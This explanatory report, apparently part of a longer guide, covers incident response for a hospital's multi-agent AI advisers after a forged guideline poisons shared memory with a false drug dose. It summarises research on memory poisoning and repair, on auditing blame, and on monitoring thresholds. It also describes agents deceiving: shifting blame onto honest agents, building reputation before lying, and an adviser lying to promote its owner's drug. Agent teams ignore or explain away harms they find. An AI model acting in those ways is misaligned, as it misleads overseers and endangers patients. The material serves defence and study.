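Few published tests meet these standards. Of the 44 security evaluations that *SoK* examined, 42 test an attack or a failure, but only 16 of those also test a defence, so most of this evidence is about how systems fail.

The most common measure is the attack success rate, which 13 of the 44 works calculate. It can mean the share of messages, agents or complete runs that an attack affects, and each work defines success in its own way. In the experiments on poisoned memory, for example, the rates were much higher when counted by run than by task. A 60% success rate in one study may therefore be less alarming than 40% in another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make the same criticism of tests on single models, where many claims that one system is safer than another rest on rates that aren't meaningfully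 comparable. *SoK* recommends naming the unit, as in "per-message" or "per-run", and stating exactly what counts as success.

Only six of the 21 works that could have compared the group with a single agent did so. Of the 36 works on effects that have no meaningful single-agent version, 12 vary the relation they study between agents. The remaining works offer little help to a hospital deciding whether to connect its advisers.

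The largest gap for the hospital is that 42 of the 44 works fix the group's membership before the test begins. The other two let agents create new ones, but only in limited numbers and under a single administrator. These tests provide almost no evidence about an adviser that joins without a record, a supplier that replaces its model overnight or an agent that keeps its access after the hospital has removed it. The hospital can test such cases itself by adding an eighth adviser halfway through a run, changing the model behind another and checking whether the monitor's false-alarm rate stays at the level the hospital set.

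## What to do after an alarm

Suppose the kidney adviser reads the forged guideline, document 318, and saves the summary "kidney patients: 500 mg twice a day" to shared memory. The correct dose is 250 mg. The coordinator uses the summary in recommendations for three patients and saves each recommendation as a case. Patient A has been taking the drug for two days, patient B's order is waiting at the pharmacy, and patient C's doctor has not yet seen the recommendation. The monitor raises an alarm only for C, whose kidney disease is so severe that 500 mg exceeds the maximum in the hospital's reference tables.

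The order of the response matters, because cleaning up too early can destroy the evidence that later steps need.

| Step | What the hospital does | Can it undo this? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the pending action | Holds C's recommendation and all waiting orders for this drug in kidney patients, including B's | Yes, unless the delay harms a patient |
| Preserve the records | Copies the logs, the shared memory and document 318 to a place no agent can reach | Nothing to undo |
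| Isolate the source | Hides document 318 from the retriever and sends the kidney adviser's reports to a pharmacist first | Yes |
| Trace the claim | Finds the summary, the three recommendations and the three saved cases | Nothing to undo |
| Withdraw authority | Cancels A's repeat prescription and the approval behind B's order | Yes, if the doctor approves again |
| Correct memory and documents | Hides the four false memory entries, then corrects or deletes them | Yes if hidden, no if deleted without a copy |
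| Check the answers | Runs the three cases again, along with similar ones | Nothing to undo |
| Decide on the agent's return | Readmits, restricts or removes the kidney adviser | Usually, but a cancelled contract may be final |

### The first hour

A pharmacist can set the dose from the reference tables while an order is on hold, so the patient can still be treated. The copying should come next, before anyone deletes a file or warns a supplier, who might replace the model behind the adviser.

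The hospital should isolate as little as it safely can. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) argues that general frameworks for handling security incidents do not adequately address AI systems whose decision-making nobody can observe. An operator may then not know how far an incident reaches and suspend the whole system unnecessarily. Switching off all seven agents would also deprive the hospital of their help with patients whose care does not involve this drug.

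Tracing is urgent because the alarm was only for patient C. The provenance records lead from C's recommendation back to the summary and document 318, and then forward to A and B. A has taken a double dose for two days. Repairing the agents' memory cannot reverse that, but tracing lets a doctor examine A.

### Why removing the source leaves the harm in place

If the hospital deletes only document 318, the summary still contains the false dose. If it also deletes the summary, three saved cases remain, and the retriever may present them to the next kidney patient's advisers as three separate precedents. Neither deletion cancels B's order at the pharmacy or stops A's prescription from renewing.

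*SoK* expresses this as "containment is not recovery". Stopping the spread does not restore a system once the effects have reached memories, documents, login credentials, delegated authority or newly created agents. Recovery requires finding all of these, revoking the authority, repairing the memory, and verifying that the system is safe again. Withdrawing the original agent's authority may not be enough if it has already delegated some of it. The review also found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention and containment, so the hospital has many more tested ways to detect a false dose than to clean up after one.

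Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, measured how much affected material remains available to agents after an ordinary correction. They deleted or corrected source records, or changed the tools those records described, and then examined what agents had derived from them, such as summaries and saved procedures. Six existing memory systems left 70% to 94% of the affected material available, and at least 92% of later actions used invalid information.

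Their own method first withdraws everything derived from the bad source, which prevents agents from using the false dose during the repair. It then rebuilds what it can from sound material and returns only the items that pass a set of tests. The drawback is that it restored only 5% to 45% of the items it considered candidates for repair, depending on the type of change and the test collection.

With complete provenance records, the withdrawal leaves nothing exposed. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links between records at random, 17.7% of the affected material stayed in use, and with 5% of the links missing, 61.8% did. These figures are close to what one would expect if each item depended on a chain of about 19 links, any of which could break:

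1 − 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 17%.

In the hospital, a chain of only three links connects document 318 to a saved case, so losing 1% of links would hide about 3% of such cases. The risk grows as agents summarize earlier summaries, which lengthens the chain.

### Correcting the memory

Many memory systems mark an outdated entry as revoked but keep it for the record. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether that mark stops agents from using the entry. They stored a revoked policy beside its replacement and asked nine models to choose an action. In two set-ups, one of them a product's default, the memory returned both policies and always ranked the revoked one first. Agents followed the revoked policy in 43% of 1,620 trials. Telling agents to ignore outdated facts lowered this only to 37%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was outdated. When a filter removed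 revoked entries before the agent read anything, no agent took the unsafe action.

The hospital should therefore hide the four entries from retrieval instead of attaching a warning to them. It must also avoid removing too much, since Patient A's saved case might contain a real allergy as well as the false dose. *MemSecBench* (2026) reports that repairs removed the poison in 86% of poisoned cases, but did so while preserving the harmless memories in only 56%. In *memorywire* (2026), deleting entries from untrusted sources was the best of seven recovery procedures. But no automatic method removed false instructions embedded in otherwise legitimate entries without also destroying good information, so a person has to edit those entries.

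*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program for more selective repair. Once someone has identified the faulty memories, the program follows the recorded links to everything that may depend on them. It keeps items that also have support from an unaffected source, removes the faulty memories, and repeats only the steps needed to produce a new answer.

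They tested it with GPT-4o on 150 invented cases in shopping, travel and customer support. They checked whether the agent now gave the right answer, and they also loaded the repaired memory into a fresh system and asked the last question again. The fourth column below combines the two results.

| Repair | Right after repair | Of those, wrong when asked again | Right both times | Model calls per case |
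|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 4.1 |
| Erase the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model judge what to redo | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Selective repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| The same, but repeating every step that can be repeated | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

Selective repair was best at getting the right answer immediately, but the language-model judge did better when the answer also had to stay right. For a dose that many future patients may receive, the hospital should repeat every step, because 18 extra model calls are a small burden compared with a second overdose.

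A hospital would have two concerns about the method. It keeps an item if even one reliable source supports part of the content, so a recommendation that took its drug from a genuine guideline and its dose from document 318 could survive. The experiment also barely tested the cleaning of derived memories, since 141 of the 143 candidates had other support and the program quarantined none. In a harder set of 50 tasks, most with several faulty memories, selective repair produced the right answer 68% of the time, compared with 54% for the next best method.

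### Checking that the answers have recovered

The hospital should start a fresh session and ask about patients A, B and C again, then ask about other kidney patients and vary the wording. If a leftover copy of the false dose affected one question in ten, 30 independent questions would still have about a 4% chance of missing it. The hospital should also ask about other drugs to check whether the repair removed correct information.

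The right answers must come from the reference tables or a pharmacist. Shen and colleagues warn that querying the same memory again is not an independent check, because it can return the same revoked entry. Superficial tests can also miss bad repairs. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, checking only the format of repaired items let through 89% of the bad ones, and checking only their performance on test tasks let through 30%, while the full set of checks let through none.

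### Accusing the wrong agent

In this case the kidney adviser did not lie, and the library and the coordinator also failed to stop the false dose. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure in these systems often has several plausible causes.

Automatic methods for assigning blame are still unreliable. *BLADE* (2026) compares eight of them on natural and staged failures. The best identified the responsible agent 66.8% of the time and the exact step that went wrong 57.6% of the time.

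A malicious agent can try to shift the blame. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) studied agents that pass a task from one to the next and sign everything they hand over. Some attackers got an honest agent to deliver the false answer. An auditor that combined signature checks with a language model then examined the signed record. Across 13 kinds of attack, the agents it blamed included the real attacker 98% of the time.

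For four of those kinds, however, the auditor always blamed two agents. If one agent complains that another sent a message with an invalid signature, either the sender is at fault or the complaint is false. Only someone who observed the exchange can tell which. The hospital's message router could be used to settle such disputes, except those about exchanges inside a supplier's servers.

The auditor did worst on falsified intermediate results, missing the attacker 17% of the time. This is the attack most like an adviser's false dose. Laws and colleagues also told the auditor to assume an attack had taken place, so the test doesn't show how often it would accuse an honest agent after an ordinary mistake.

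Honest dissent can also set off an alarm. If the infections adviser rejects the usual antibiotic because it alone has read a laboratory report of resistant bacteria, someone should check the report with the laboratory before restricting the adviser. If the report is genuine, the hospital should clear the alarm from the adviser's record.

Whether a false claim was a lie matters only when the hospital later decides what to do about the agent or its supplier. It matters then because a supplier that expects to lose its contract over an honest mistake has a reason to hide future mistakes.

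### Responses that suit weak evidence

A single alarm is usually weak evidence, so the hospital's first response should be reversible. It can hold an order, hide a memory entry, or have a pharmacist read an adviser's reports before the coordinator does. If the alarm proves false, the main loss is time, so the pharmacist should review urgent orders first.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a more gradual response that weakens suspicious memories over time and strengthens sound ones. This might suit an entry about which clinic answers fastest. But a weakened entry that lists a false dose can still lead to a patient receiving that dose, so the hospital should hide doubtful doses completely until someone has checked them.

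Deleting the only copy of an entry, cancelling a contract or publicly accusing a supplier of fraud requires much stronger evidence. Before any of these steps, a person should at least trace the claim to its origin, rule out a forged source, and hear the supplier's explanation.

### Deciding whether an agent may return

*To trust or not to trust* (2025) tests an automatic rule that removes an agent if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries look like violations. The rule caught every attacker in the experiment and removed no honest agent when there was no attack. But it would miss an adviser that lied about its owner's drug in one query out of 20, because only about 5% of that adviser's messages would look like violations.

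Good behaviour during a trial period is weak evidence too, because a dishonest adviser could wait until the trial ended before deceiving anyone, like the attackers in *MiniRep* (2026) that build a good reputation first.

The decision should therefore depend on whether the hospital has found and fixed the cause. The kidney adviser can return once the hospital has removed the forgery and the adviser passes tests with new forgeries, including some that cite unpublished data. At first, the coordinator could ignore its reports while a pharmacist compares them with the final recommendations. If the hospital found that the heart adviser had lied to promote its owner's antibiotic, good test results would not remove the motive, so replacing the adviser would be safer than readmitting it. Until a replacement was ready, the hospital could exclude it from every question involving its owner's drugs or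 their rivals.

### Who is responsible

A response can fail because everyone assumes someone else is handling it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found it in teams of language-model agents. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both requirements.

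A single agent did the whole job in some runs, while in others a manager divided it among eight programmers running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but one and five points with two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from how capable its model is.

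The researchers used another model to read the sepsis transcripts. Teams tested the finished program less often and discovered harm less often. When they did discover it, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of the gap on the news task.

Peer review among the agents did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. Telling every programmer it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap on the sepsis task either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, helped more often. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

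Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and all the agents were cooperative, so the results do not show how a team would handle a deceptive agent. A safety lead could itself be an insider, and its power to change everything would make it an attractive target. The hospital's lead should be a person, such as the chief pharmacist, with a deputy on every shift. That person needs a written plan and the authority to hold any order and suspend any agent without asking the supplier.

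The response plan can draw on the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), which includes sample procedures for attacks on agents' memory and on retrieved documents, and a matrix for assigning responsibilities. Each procedure covers detection, triage, containment and recovery, according to the coalition's *Defending AI Systems*.

Large AI developers also have legal duties to report incidents. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California already requires reports within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These laws target companies that build the most advanced models, so the chief pharmacist should also be responsible for warning other hospitals that may have received the same forged guideline.
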